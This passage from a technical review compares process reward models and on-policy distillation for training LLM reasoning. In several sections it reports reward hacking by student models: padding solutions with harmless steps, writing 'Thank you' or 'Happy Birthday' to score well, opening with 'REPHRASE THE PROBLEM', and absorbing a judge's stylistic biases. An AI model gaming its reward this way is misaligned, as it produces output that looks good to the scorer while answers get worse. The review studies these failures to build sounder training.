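When step scores are summed, a student that gets a positive score for each harmless step can always earn more by writing another one. In the four-step example, the values add up to 1.2. If the student restates the problem ten more times, at 0.5 each, the total becomes 6.2, and the answer is still wrong. A correct three-step solution can earn at most 3 from its values, plus 1 for the outcome. Summing also compounds the PRM's errors, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out, because a step with a mistakenly high score adds to the total of every step before it.

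A student can also exploit the sum without padding. In a training example from Cheng and colleagues, a rollout began with three steps of general thinking, followed by six solution steps that contained errors. The thinking steps had positive scores and the incorrect solution steps had negative ones. Summing the scores therefore made the thinking more likely and the solution less likely, which pushed the student towards thinking about problems without solving them.

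*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that students trained on mathematics have learned either to add many correct but unnecessary steps or to write extremely few, without getting more answers right in either case. A student may write too few steps if the scores are mostly negative or the baseline penalises extra steps. When Cheng and colleagues used the average score per step as the baseline, the student put its whole answer into one enormous step, so a step-by-step scorer had no separate steps to score.

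Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold from every score and reduces anything still positive to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, "Understand pattern" earns 0 instead of 0.98, and a meaningless step that used to score 0.13 now scores −0.77. The other remedy, Delta, uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so most of the scores cancel in the sum. Both limit what a solution can earn from its steps, and Gao and colleagues report that both stabilised training for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Clipping seems to risk favouring solutions with very few steps, since a step can lose points but never gain them.

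### Rewarding progress

Progress scores can't accumulate through padding, because their sum depends only on where the solution starts and ends:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_n - V_0$$

Restating the problem ten times adds zero. Making an error and then repairing it adds −0.4 and +0.4.

Summing them from each step onwards would still spread the blame, however. In the example, steps 1, 2 and 3 would all get −0.4, because the error lies ahead of the first two. Setlur and colleagues therefore give each step only its own progress, and add the ordinary outcome signal. The multiplier for a step $a$ after prefix $s$ is

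$$Q^{\text{student}}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\text{prover}}(s,a)$$

$Q^{\text{student}}$ is the student's chance of success after the step, which the outcome rewards estimate. $A^{\text{prover}}$ is the progress the step makes for another model, the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to this progress.

The prover has to differ from the student because ordinary reinforcement learning already rewards the student's own progress on average. The average outcome after a step is the value at that point, and subtracting a baseline for the prefix leaves the progress made by the step. Scoring the student's own progress exactly would reduce the noise in the update but wouldn't change its average direction.

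A prover can also be too strong. One natural choice of prover gives the student $K$ attempts and counts a success if any is right, which turns a chance of success $q$ into $1-(1-q)^K$. With $K = 4$, the drop from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example becomes a drop from 0.94 to 0.34, so the error stands out more. With $K = 32$, the prover almost always succeeds either way, and the drop shrinks to about 0.03. A very weak prover also shows little drop, because it fails from almost every prefix.

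Setlur and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning on MATH, using Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters that had already trained on correct solutions. Progress scores raised the models' accuracy by 11 and 15 per cent, at least 7 per cent more than outcome rewards did, and matched the accuracy of outcome rewards in about a sixth as many training iterations. The best prover for both students was the original 2-billion-parameter model, though both soon surpassed it. In most distillation, a weaker teacher would make the student worse.

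The students also kept more variety in their answers. With 64 attempts per problem, the smaller one solved more problems after training with progress scores than it had before reinforcement learning, but fewer after outcome training. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to progress scores rewarding good steps even in failed answers. The sixfold reduction is in training iterations and excludes the completions needed to train the PRM. The answers were also at most 512 tokens long, and it is unclear how well a PRM could track progress through the much longer reasoning of current models.

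When the reward was the prover's value instead of its progress, the student learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover would still succeed after that line, so the line earned a high score. On one algebra problem, the student rephrased the question, wrote in capitals that it would plug in the values and simplify, and then answered −2 instead of −12. The same thing happened in several training runs.

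### Taking the worst step

When developers use PRMs to select answers, they usually score a whole solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues apply the same rule in training. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero.

Score the correct steps in the example +1 and the false multiplication −1, and count the final subtraction as correct. The totals before the baseline are then:

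| Step | Score | Summing | Taking the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| 2. Adds correctly | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3. Multiplies wrongly | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4. Subtracts correctly | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Summing the step scores reinforces the restatement most, even though the solution fails. Taking the minimum gives steps 1 to 3 the same penalty, so it still penalizes good steps that come before an error, much as an outcome reward does. Its advantage is that extra harmless steps earn nothing. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the minimum that gives lower scores more weight.

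The study trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The mixed condition used step scores for every problem, but the grader had the correct answers to only a tenth of them. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks for the best checkpoint from each run.

| Student | Before training | Outcome only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
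| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30 per cent as many training steps. Combining the two did best for all three students. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination led outcome rewards by five points, but 4.5 of those points came from one small competition, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent. The smaller leads for the other two students depend much less on that competition, so the benefit is probably real but closer to three or four points.

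Taking the minimum step score delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. With step scores alone, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model began to fail at around training step 270. Its step scores kept rising while its answers got worse, until it was writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A PRM of this kind reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether more steps follow. "Thank you" contains no mathematical error, so it can score well, and when it is the only step, its score is also the minimum. Cheng and colleagues saw exploitation in every run that used only step scores.

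### Tying step scores to outcomes

Having known answers for some problems helps because a student that writes "Happy Birthday" on one of them fails the grader's check. Cheng and colleagues' runs that mixed step scores with outcome rewards were about as stable as training on outcomes alone, even though only a tenth of the problems had answers. The balance between the two signals still matters. When they doubled the weight of the step scores, the run collapsed at step 365, only four training steps after long, repetitive answers that still ended in the right result began to appear. Withholding the outcome reward from such answers didn't help much, because the student found forms of repetition that the filter couldn't detect.

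PRIME, Cui and colleagues' method, keeps retraining the PRM as the student trains. The implicit PRM starts as a copy of the student, so every token score is initially zero. In each round, the student answers a batch of problems, the grader marks every answer, and the PRM learns from those marks. The student's update then combines the PRM's token scores with the outcome reward.

PRIME was tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B after some supervised fine-tuning, with 256 problems per round and four answers to each. After 240 rounds, the student's average on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks had risen from 28.8 per cent to 41.0, compared with 36.9 for training with outcome rewards alone. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome rewards alone in 40 per cent as many rounds. Each round took 680 seconds instead of 531, mostly because the PRM was also being trained, so PRIME reached that reward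 in about half the time.

Retraining the PRM was essential to this result. When Cui and colleagues froze a PRM trained on 500,000 extra examples, it started out accurate but got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as the student changed. A PRM that kept learning from the student's answers became more accurate. Starting from a plain copy of the student also worked better than starting from the PRM trained on extra examples. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) deals with the same problem by penalising the student for moving far from the version that produced the PRM's training data.

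PRIME's token scores can't add information beyond the grader's marks, but they can distribute credit better across a solution's tokens, for instance if the PRM learns over many rollouts that a certain kind of step tends to come before a failure.

It is less certain how much this adds to well-tuned outcome training. Cheng and colleagues compared models on five mathematics benchmarks, where the final PRIME model averaged 48.9 per cent and their own outcome-only model, trained from the same base model but on different data, averaged 48.3. PRIME's four-point lead over its own baseline may therefore depend partly on how good that baseline was.

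*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for code that ties the reasoning score more strictly to the outcome by counting it only when the program passes its tests. This prevents failed answers from being rewarded for reasoning that looks good, but it also denies credit to correct steps in failed answers, and giving that credit was one of the main reasons for scoring steps.

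### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek's report on R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Cui and colleagues describe three obstacles and say that DeepSeek reached similar conclusions:

- Reasoning doesn't divide naturally into steps, and it is often unclear whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A fixed PRM invites exploitation, while retraining it normally requires new step labels.
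- Building the PRM adds a costly stage to training.

DeepSeek had reason to expect little benefit from process reward models (PRMs). In its earlier DeepSeekMath experiments, PRMs with automatic labels improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2 per cent, according to Setlur and colleagues.

PRIME addresses much of this, since it needs neither step boundaries nor step labels and learns during training. But it still requires a grader for the final answer, so it can't extend reinforcement learning to tasks where nobody can check the result. Step scores alone could in principle do that, but students exploited such scores every time in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The positive results come from students of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so they are weak evidence against DeepSeek's judgement about training at a much larger scale. The collapse of Gernitis's process-reward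 run suggests that instability remains a practical problem.

Better PRMs may help, but a PRM's accuracy at finding errors doesn't fully show how useful it is for training. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge a PRM by the student it produces. Cheng and colleagues' results support this, since the same PRM led to either a collapse or a ten-point improvement, depending on how they combined its scores.

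*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical reason for caution about partial credit. It proves, for a simplified model, that rewarding mediocre outputs can stall learning for an arbitrarily long time if the student is much more likely to write them than the best ones. In that case, a reward that wrongly gives mediocre outputs a low score can speed up learning. The analysis covers scores for whole answers, but value scores that reward promising beginnings might stall learning in a similar way.

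### How a judge's preferences become the student's

A scorer can make errors that have nothing to do with mathematics. Suppose a language model judges the steps and gives each formally worded step 0.1 more than a plainly worded one. Because the student's rollouts vary in formality, the baseline doesn't cancel this difference. The more formal rollouts get higher advantages, and each update makes formal wording a little more likely. If the step scores are summed, a fully formal 20-step solution gets 2 extra points, twice the reward for a correct answer.

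The PRM in Cheng and colleagues' example had this sort of preference, scoring general thinking above attempts at a solution. They note that such preferences can be useful because habits like checking and backtracking improve reasoning. A preference for length can work the same way. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists length and position among the known biases of reward models, along with a preference for explanations that don't match the reasoning behind the answer. These failures are extreme cases, and the scorers were PRMs trained for mathematics rather than general-purpose judges. A mild stylistic preference would be harder to notice because it might not lower accuracy.

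The remedies for padding reduce the effect of the judge's preference for formal wording but don't remove it. When only the worst step counts, this preference adds at most 0.1 to a solution's score instead of 2. Progress scores cancel a bonus that applies equally before and after a step, but not one that the judge gives to the step itself. Counting step scores only for correct answers stops formal wording from making up for a wrong result, but it can still determine which of two correct solutions scores higher.

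GRPO can even magnify a judge's slight preference. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct, so the outcome part of the advantage is zero, and the judge's totals are 3.02, 3.00, 3.00 and 2.98. Dividing the differences from the mean by the group's standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, about as large as those that normally separate right answers from wrong ones. Cui and colleagues train only on problems of medium difficulty for the student, which should remove most groups like this. PRIME also has no judge whose preferences the student could learn, but if long answers happen to pass more often, its PRM can still learn to reward the wording typical of long answers.

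## What the reported compute savings measure

Most claims that on-policy distillation saves compute are based on three figures. The Qwen team reported that it took a tenth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning did. Thinking Machines reported a 9- to 30-fold saving in one experiment and a 50- to 100-fold saving in another. The baselines differ, and none of the figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. A developer that already has a good teacher can ignore that compute, but for anyone else it can offset the entire saving.

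### A tenth of the GPU hours

The Qwen team started from a student that had already gone through off-policy distillation, then continued its training in two different ways. Thinking Machines reprints the results from the Qwen3 technical report:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
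| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

A GPU hour is one processor working for one hour, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. Distillation scored higher on both tests, so it probably needed less than a tenth of the hours to match reinforcement learning's 67.6 per cent. The gap in scores is less certain than the gap in hours, because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so 6.8 points is about two problems.

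The reported GPU hours cover only the last stage, so they leave out the off-policy distillation that preceded both runs and the training of the teacher used for on-policy distillation. Hugging Face notes that the teacher was a larger Qwen3 model. Qwen had trained that model for release anyway, so for Qwen the tenfold saving was real. A developer without such a model would have to train one first, and post-training a larger model would probably take more than the 16,000 hours saved.

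### 9 to 30 times fewer operations

Thinking Machines tried to replicate this result and counted FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications) instead of hours. After fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts, its student model scored 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME. The company then compared the compute required for two ways to reach 70 per cent. The figures below are in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations).

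| Stage | AIME 2024 | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the first 400,000 prompts | 60% | 850 | 380 |
| Further fine-tuning, to 2 million prompts | About 70%, extrapolated | 3,400 | 1,500 |
| On-policy distillation instead | 70% | 84 | 82 |

On-policy distillation takes 166 exaFLOPs, 84 for the teacher's scoring and 82 for the student. If the teacher's answers for fine-tuning already exist, fine-tuning takes only the student's 1,500 exaFLOPs, and the ratio is 1,500 / 166 ≈ 9. If the teacher still has to generate them, fine-tuning takes 4,900 exaFLOPs, and the ratio is 4,900 / 166 ≈ 30. The post also suggests a saving of about 18 times in GPU hours, because a teacher can score many tokens in parallel. That figure matches 1,500 / 82, which leaves out the compute for the teacher's scoring.

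The baseline in all these ratios is supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines estimated its performance at 2 million prompts from smaller datasets instead of running it at that scale. On those datasets, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts. The company calls the estimate optimistic for fine-tuning because the trend might stall. The target accuracy is at least within reach of fine-tuning, since another model of the same size reached 86 per cent that way, though its developers didn't say how many prompts they used.

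The post's table lists reinforcement learning with a score of 68 per cent and a relative efficiency of "≈1×", but gives no FLOPs. The company judged that Qwen's 17,920 GPU hours were similar to the compute needed for fine-tuning on 2 million prompts, given "some reasonable assumptions". This conversion is rough, because 1,500 exaFLOPs spread over 17,920 GPU hours is 23 trillion operations per second on each GPU, only a few per cent of what a modern training GPU can do. That rate is plausible for reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text one token at a time, but fine-tuning usually runs much closer to full speed. The 9- to 30-fold saving is therefore weak evidence of any saving over reinforcement learning.

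The ratios also leave out the first stage of fine-tuning, on 400,000 prompts. The compute listed for further fine-tuning is four times that of the first stage, so it covers only the additional 1.6 million prompts. A developer starting from the base model has to run the first stage whichever method comes next. Including it lowers the ratios from 9 and 30 to 1,880 / 546 ≈ 3.4 and 6,130 / 1,396 ≈ 4.4.

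The company overstated the compute used for distillation by counting a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although it had used the 8-billion-parameter one. With the smaller teacher's compute, distillation would take about 103 exaFLOPs, and the ratio of 9 would rise to about 15.

### 50 to 100 times, once there is a teacher

The largest reported saving, a 50- to 100-fold reduction in compute, comes from an experiment in which a model trained by reinforcement learning taught a fresh copy of its own base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer updates, so each update must also have used roughly 5 to 14 times less compute.

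Thinking Machines gives two reasons why on-policy distillation would use less compute than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has to let answers run to nearly their full length, because an unfinished answer gets no reward, while a teacher can score the opening of an answer before the rest is written. Token scores are also less noisy than a single grade, so each update needs fewer rollouts. The post doesn't give FLOPs or GPU hours for either run, so the claimed saving of 50 to 100 times is more of an estimate than a measurement.

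The figure also excludes the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. Suppose that run costs 1 and each distillation costs 1/50.

| Students needed | Reinforcement learning for each | One teacher, then distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.2 |

For a single student, distillation adds 2 per cent to the compute used to train the teacher. With ten students, the total is about one eighth of the compute needed to train each student the way the teacher was trained. Even this overstates the benefit if the ten students are identical, because a developer can simply copy the teacher's weights. The saving is useful when the students differ, for example when a developer has trained the base model on new documents and wants to add the same mathematical skill again. This experiment does not show whether distilling into such a student would still take only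 1/50 of the teacher's training compute.

Others tend to omit the caveat when they cite the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites the 50- to 100-fold saving as evidence for dense supervision without mentioning the compute used by the teacher. The sixfold speed-up for step scores likewise excludes the compute used by the scorer.

### Searching and copying

Thinking Machines attributes the large gap in compute to search, which reinforcement learning has to do and distillation doesn't. The post compares this to scientific research, where finding a result takes much longer than explaining it. It also contrasts reinforcement learning with pre-training, which has to find good values for billions of parameters and is much harder to shortcut.

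If this explanation is right, the teacher's dense scores help the student copy a behavior quickly but don't replace the search that found it. A dense signal should then save a lot of compute when the teacher has already learned a behavior the student can easily adopt, and perhaps not much otherwise.

### Distillation and GRPO at equal compute

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, give the most thorough test of this so far. They first used a language model to search 406 on-policy distillation papers for earlier comparisons. Of these papers, 170 used a separate teacher at least as large as the student, and 70 of those compared distillation with GRPO. Only three claimed that distillation took less compute, and none of them measured compute in FLOPs.

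Their own experiments use a simple cost formula. For a student with $N_s$ parameters and a teacher with $N_t$, each generated token costs

$$\text{GRPO} = 10N_s \qquad \text{distillation} = 10N_s + 2N_t$$

For each token, the student uses $2N_s$ FLOPs to generate it, $2N_s$ to recompute its log-probability and $6N_s$ for the update. The teacher adds one forward pass. A teacher the same size as the student therefore increases the compute per token by 20 per cent. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, each token takes nearly five times as much compute as the student uses alone.

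GRPO generally outperformed distillation from ready-made Qwen3 teachers of up to 32 billion parameters when both used the same amount of compute. The gap was especially wide on code, where a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46.4 per cent with 0.6 exaFLOPs of GRPO. Distillation peaked at 36.7 per cent after 45.7 exaFLOPs with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, and at 28.7 per cent after 68.7 exaFLOPs with a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

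Liu and colleagues sorted mathematics problems into eight groups by difficulty and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on each group separately. One group held problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and a teacher solved more than 60 per cent of the time. GRPO's final accuracy on similar problems was higher than distillation's peak, even though dense feedback should help most when outcome rewards are nearly always zero. Distillation did better on outside competitions after training on three of the eight groups. The teacher was weakest on those three, so its help probably had little to do with solving the training problems.

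Part of the extra compute went to generating longer answers. When a 4-billion-parameter student learned from an outside teacher of the same size, its answers averaged over 7,000 tokens by the ninth update. With GRPO, answers stayed between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens for about 55 updates. The distilled student therefore generated around five times as much text per update.

The limit on answer length may have worked against distillation. Most of the mathematics runs cut answers off at 7,168 tokens, while the outside teachers averaged around 12,000 on the competition problems. A student that learned to write like the teacher would reach the limit before it could learn how the teacher finishes. This can't be the whole explanation, because distillation also failed with a limit of 16,384 tokens. At that limit, distillation lowered a 4-billion-parameter student's score from 51 to about 36 per cent,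 whereas GRPO raised it to 57.7. The student had been fine-tuned in much the same way as the one in the Thinking Machines experiment.

Both methods also sampled eight rollouts per problem. GRPO needs a group of rollouts to compute its baseline, but distillation doesn't. When Liu and colleagues gave distillation one rollout per problem and eight times as many updates, a 4-billion-parameter student with an outside teacher scored 47.7 per cent on the mathematics competitions, above GRPO at equal compute. Matching the group size therefore favoured GRPO in that setting. Distillation's advantage disappeared on code and when mathematics was only part of the training mix, so the case against outside teachers seems strong in those two cases but much weaker for mathematics alone.

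They also tried the training library and a newer pair of 9-billion-parameter models that Thinking Machines now recommends for its recipe. After 40 updates, GRPO scored 54.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME and distillation scored 1.3 per cent, with nearly every answer running into the length limit. This suggests that the published saving doesn't necessarily hold for other pairs of models, though one short run doesn't refute the original result, which used different models and a larger batch.

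### When the teacher is the student's own checkpoint

The results were very different when the teacher was a copy of the student trained with GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model needed 10.1 exaFLOPs of GRPO to reach 33.9 per cent on the competitions. Distilling that checkpoint into a fresh copy of the base model took 1.6 exaFLOPs with eight rollouts per problem and 0.2 with one, a 50-fold saving over GRPO.

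This independently supports the largest Thinking Machines figure and, like that figure, leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Training the teacher and then distilling it takes 10.1 + 0.2 = 10.3 exaFLOPs, compared with 10.1 for training the teacher and using it directly. The saving was 56-fold for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on mathematics, but only 2.4-fold for Qwen on code, where GRPO already needed little compute.

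The outside teachers also scored every token, so density alone can't explain why one kind of teacher worked so much better. The search explanation fits better, because GRPO had found a strategy that this base model could carry out. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence from the models' weights. By one measure of distance, GRPO had moved the 4-billion-parameter model 1.33 from its base, while the outside model of the same size was 162 away. Two hundred updates of distillation from that outside model moved the student only 3.76. They treat this as a plausible mechanism, but the evidence is only suggestive because two models can behave alike with very different weights.

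One result doesn't fit the copying explanation. The Olmo student reached 51 per cent although its teacher scored only 40, and Liu and colleagues don't know why.

### Counting the teachers when merging specialists

Distilling a checkpoint into its own base model gains nothing if the developer wants only that checkpoint. It can be worthwhile if the developer has several specialists and wants one model with all their skills. The fair comparison is then with training one model on all the domains with GRPO, and it has to include the compute used to train every specialist.

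Liu and colleagues ran this comparison from the same 4-billion-parameter base:

| | Mathematics and code | Plus instruction following and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training the specialists (exaFLOPs) | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Distilling them into one student | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Total saving against joint GRPO, at its accuracy | 42.0% | 31.6% |

Joint GRPO did not reach the merged student's average accuracy within the tested budget. One reason may be that training on several domains together changes answer length. When the training included mathematics, answers to coding problems grew to 3.6 times the length of the code specialist's. The specialists could also use different settings for each domain, although a joint version with the same settings still fell short. On instruction following, however, joint training did better than the specialist.

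This result is better evidence than any of the three headline figures because it includes all the compute used for the teachers and still shows a saving from distillation. That saving is a third to two-fifths, much smaller than a 10- or 50-fold reduction. No laboratory has published the same comparison for a frontier model, so the convenience of training specialists separately may matter as much to developers as the compute saving.

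### Smaller comparisons from 2026

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that GRPO did better than distillation from a much larger teacher. The students had 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, and the teacher had 27 billion. On 16 benchmarks that combine images and text, distillation raised the smaller student's score from 41.0 to 41.9 per cent, and GRPO raised it to 43.8. The larger student's score rose from 56.8 to 57.7 with distillation and to 58.7 with GRPO. On ten text-only benchmarks unlike the training data, distillation made both students worse and GRPO made both better. According to Liu and colleagues, distillation also took longer than GRPO in these experiments.

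Self-distillation looks better, and it doesn't require training a separate teacher. Hübotter and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model feedback on its own attempts at chemistry problems. The model took 50 minutes to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in five hours, and after five hours it was more than 10 points ahead. This sixfold speed-up is in wall-clock time and includes the teacher's scoring. It comes from the task where the method did best, though in several other cases an hour of self-distillation came close to matching five hours of GRPO.

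*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* reports that a variant of distillation scored about 1 to 3 points above GRPO on the same hardware, but gives no significance test. When the models had several attempts at each problem, GRPO did better on one of the four benchmarks.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) distils a sharpened version of a model's output distribution and needs no reference answers. Over 300 updates, the method beat GRPO by 4 to 5 points on three mathematics benchmarks. The runs were very small, and 39 per cent of GRPO's groups gave no update because every answer in them got the same reward. Applying the method to a model already trained with GRPO raised its AIME score to 12.9 per cent, compared with 10.8 for either method alone. That model had two rounds of training, so the result doesn't show that the combination is better at equal compute.

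The same problem affects *PADD* (2026), which adds a teacher's scores to GRPO and reports gains of more than 8 per cent in mathematics. Using the teacher lengthened training by 20 to 32 per cent, and GRPO alone might have achieved some of the gain if it had run for that much longer.

### Where the time goes

FLOPs allow comparisons that don't depend on hardware, but they don't correspond closely to time, because scoring a rollout is much faster than generating it. *STEPS* (2026) reports timings for a teacher the same size as the student. The teacher's pass took 6.7 to 9.4 seconds per update, while generating the rollouts and updating the student took 117 to 131 seconds. The teacher therefore added 5 to 7 per cent to the time, compared with the 20 per cent it adds to the number of operations under the formula above.

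Adding teachers needn't slow training much either. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), an ordinary update took 868 seconds with one 4-billion-parameter teacher and 1,043 seconds when three frozen models, one of them twice as large, replaced it.

With a very large teacher, however, the teacher's passes and the student's rollouts can together take up most of the time, as they do in *SAVOR* (2026), which distils a 30-billion-parameter teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. *SAVOR* scores each rollout once and uses it for three updates. This cut the number of tokens the teacher scored by 67 per cent and the training time by 28 per cent, with almost the same accuracy. *REVO* reuses rollouts even more. In its experiments, generation took about 70 per cent of the time in ordinary distillation. *REVO* finished 50 rounds of ten updates each in 5.5 hours, while ordinary distillation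 took 10 hours for 200 rounds and produced a worse student. Both methods saved much less time than the reduction in rollouts would suggest, because the extra updates also take time.

Rollout length can affect the compute savings more than everything else. LMSYS trained a 35-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems with shorter answers, then used it to teach the checkpoint it had started from. The student's answers dropped from about 18,600 tokens to mostly 5,500 to 6,700 after the first update, and its accuracy rose from 84.6 to 89.5 per cent. Each later update therefore required generating and scoring about a third as much text. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) also reports a run, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, in which updates soon took less time than in plain reinforcement learning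 because the rollouts were shorter.

A developer also has to keep the teacher available. A 32-billion-parameter teacher needs 64 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and GPUs reserved for it may sit idle while the student generates text. Idle time counts towards GPU hours but not FLOPs. LMSYS avoided this idle time by running rollouts, scoring and training in turn on the same eight GPUs.

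The amount of data needed to transfer the teacher's scores depends on how many are sent per token. For a batch of 256 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, one log-probability per token takes about 5 megabytes at two bytes each. The teacher's full distribution over 150,000 tokens would take about 770 gigabytes, so a system that uses full distributions has to avoid sending them whole between machines.

Some hosted models don't return token probabilities. *OmniOPD* (2026) has such a teacher check sections of the student's text and also generate some text. It estimates that this takes 1.75 times as much teacher compute as having the teacher write complete solutions for fine-tuning. Having the teacher generate text removes most of its compute advantage, because generating a token takes about eight times as much compute as reading one under the paper's assumptions.

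Partial rollouts are the simplest way to reduce this compute, since halving the length of each rollout roughly halves the work of generation, scoring and the update. But the student then gets no feedback on the second half of its answers, including when to stop, so shortening rollouts is safe only if the student can learn most of what it needs from the opening tokens.

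## How many of the teacher's token scores are needed

Cutting a rollout short discards the scores at its end. Training code can also keep the whole rollout and discard scores anywhere in it by setting those tokens' advantages to zero. The masked tokens still serve as context for both models but don't contribute to the update. In experiments from 2026, masking most of the scores often made little difference to learning, and sometimes the student did better. This suggests that not every score gives the student new information.

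### Masking tokens at random

*DIAL-OPD* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, averaging the loss over a random share of the tokens in each rollout. The student scored 30.2 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when trained on every token, and 38.4 per cent when trained on a random 80 per cent of them for the same number of updates. Every share tested from 40 to 90 per cent beat the full set. Most of this advantage disappeared when the student was as large as the teacher. That student scored 70.6 per cent with 10 per cent of the tokens, 72.6 with 30 per cent and 71.2 with all of them.

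Zhao, Xin and colleagues suggest that a small student has too little capacity to absorb every noisy score. That explanation doesn't fit well with random selection, because a random subset contains the same mix of useful and useless tokens as the full set. On average it pushes the student in the same direction, only with more noise. The noise may itself have helped, or the full-token run may have scored low by chance. All the comparisons use that run as their baseline, so they aren't independent evidence. The result for the larger student is easier to interpret. A 500-problem test has a standard error of about two points, so the other 90 per cent of the scores added no measurable improvement.

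Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, trained students on the teacher's scores for as few as one random token per rollout, out of thousands. With one token, the student improved in all nine teacher–student pairs. In the three pairs they describe most fully, the improvement was 37 to 47 per cent of that from using every token. Using 0.1 per cent of the tokens, or three to four per rollout, gave about 90 per cent of the every-token improvement in two of these pairs and about half in the third.

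Random masking shows that many scores can be dropped, but not why. The dropped scores might carry no information because the token was predictable, or they might repeat information in other scores. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that control which tokens are kept.

### Predictable tokens

A token can be predictable for both models, such as the comma after "Yes" in the earlier example. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, sorted tokens by two quantities that training computes anyway. One is the reverse KL at that position. The other is the student's entropy,

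$$h_t = -\sum_v S(v \mid c_t)\log S(v \mid c_t)$$

which is near zero when the student is almost certain of the next token. At 40 to 47 per cent of positions, the student was confident and the teacher agreed. The student was uncertain at another 40 to 52 per cent. At the remaining 3 to 15 per cent, the student was confident and the teacher disagreed.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the tokens by a combined score, with $\hat h$ and $\hat\delta$ standing for the entropy and the divergence after rescaling to between 0 and 1:

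$$s_t = 1 - (1-\hat h_t)(1-\hat\delta_t)$$

This score is high when either quantity is high and near zero only when both are low. They trained one student on the top half of the tokens and another on the bottom half. The accuracies below are for MATH-500.

| Teacher and student | All tokens | Top half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B to 4B | 76.7 | 79.1 | 72.3 |
| Llama, 70B to 8B | 71.0 | 74.7 | 67.4 |
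| Qwen2.5, 14B to 1.5B | 55.1 | 56.2 | 50.3 |

Both halves contain the same number of tokens, so the gap of 6 to 7 points must come from which tokens each half contains. This is good evidence that predictability is part of the explanation. The top half also did at least as well as the full set.

The same idea helps Direct-OPD, whose score ignores how likely a token was to begin with. To correct for this, Zhao, Yang and colleagues rank positions by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the small model's checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning, $P$ and $Q$:

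$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

If all other tokens are grouped as one alternative, raising a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.40 gives a divergence of 0.024. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 gives a divergence nearly 3,000 times smaller.

Keeping only the top 10 per cent of positions by this measure did better than keeping all of them in seven of eight settings and equally well in the eighth. The average gain was small, at 0.95 points on 93 held-out problems, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.40 to 1.54. Zhao, Yang and colleagues also found that training on the top slice beat training on a random 10 per cent. Training on the bottom slice, where the small model had barely changed, made the student worse than it had been before training and eventually made it collapse.

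### Scores that repeat each other

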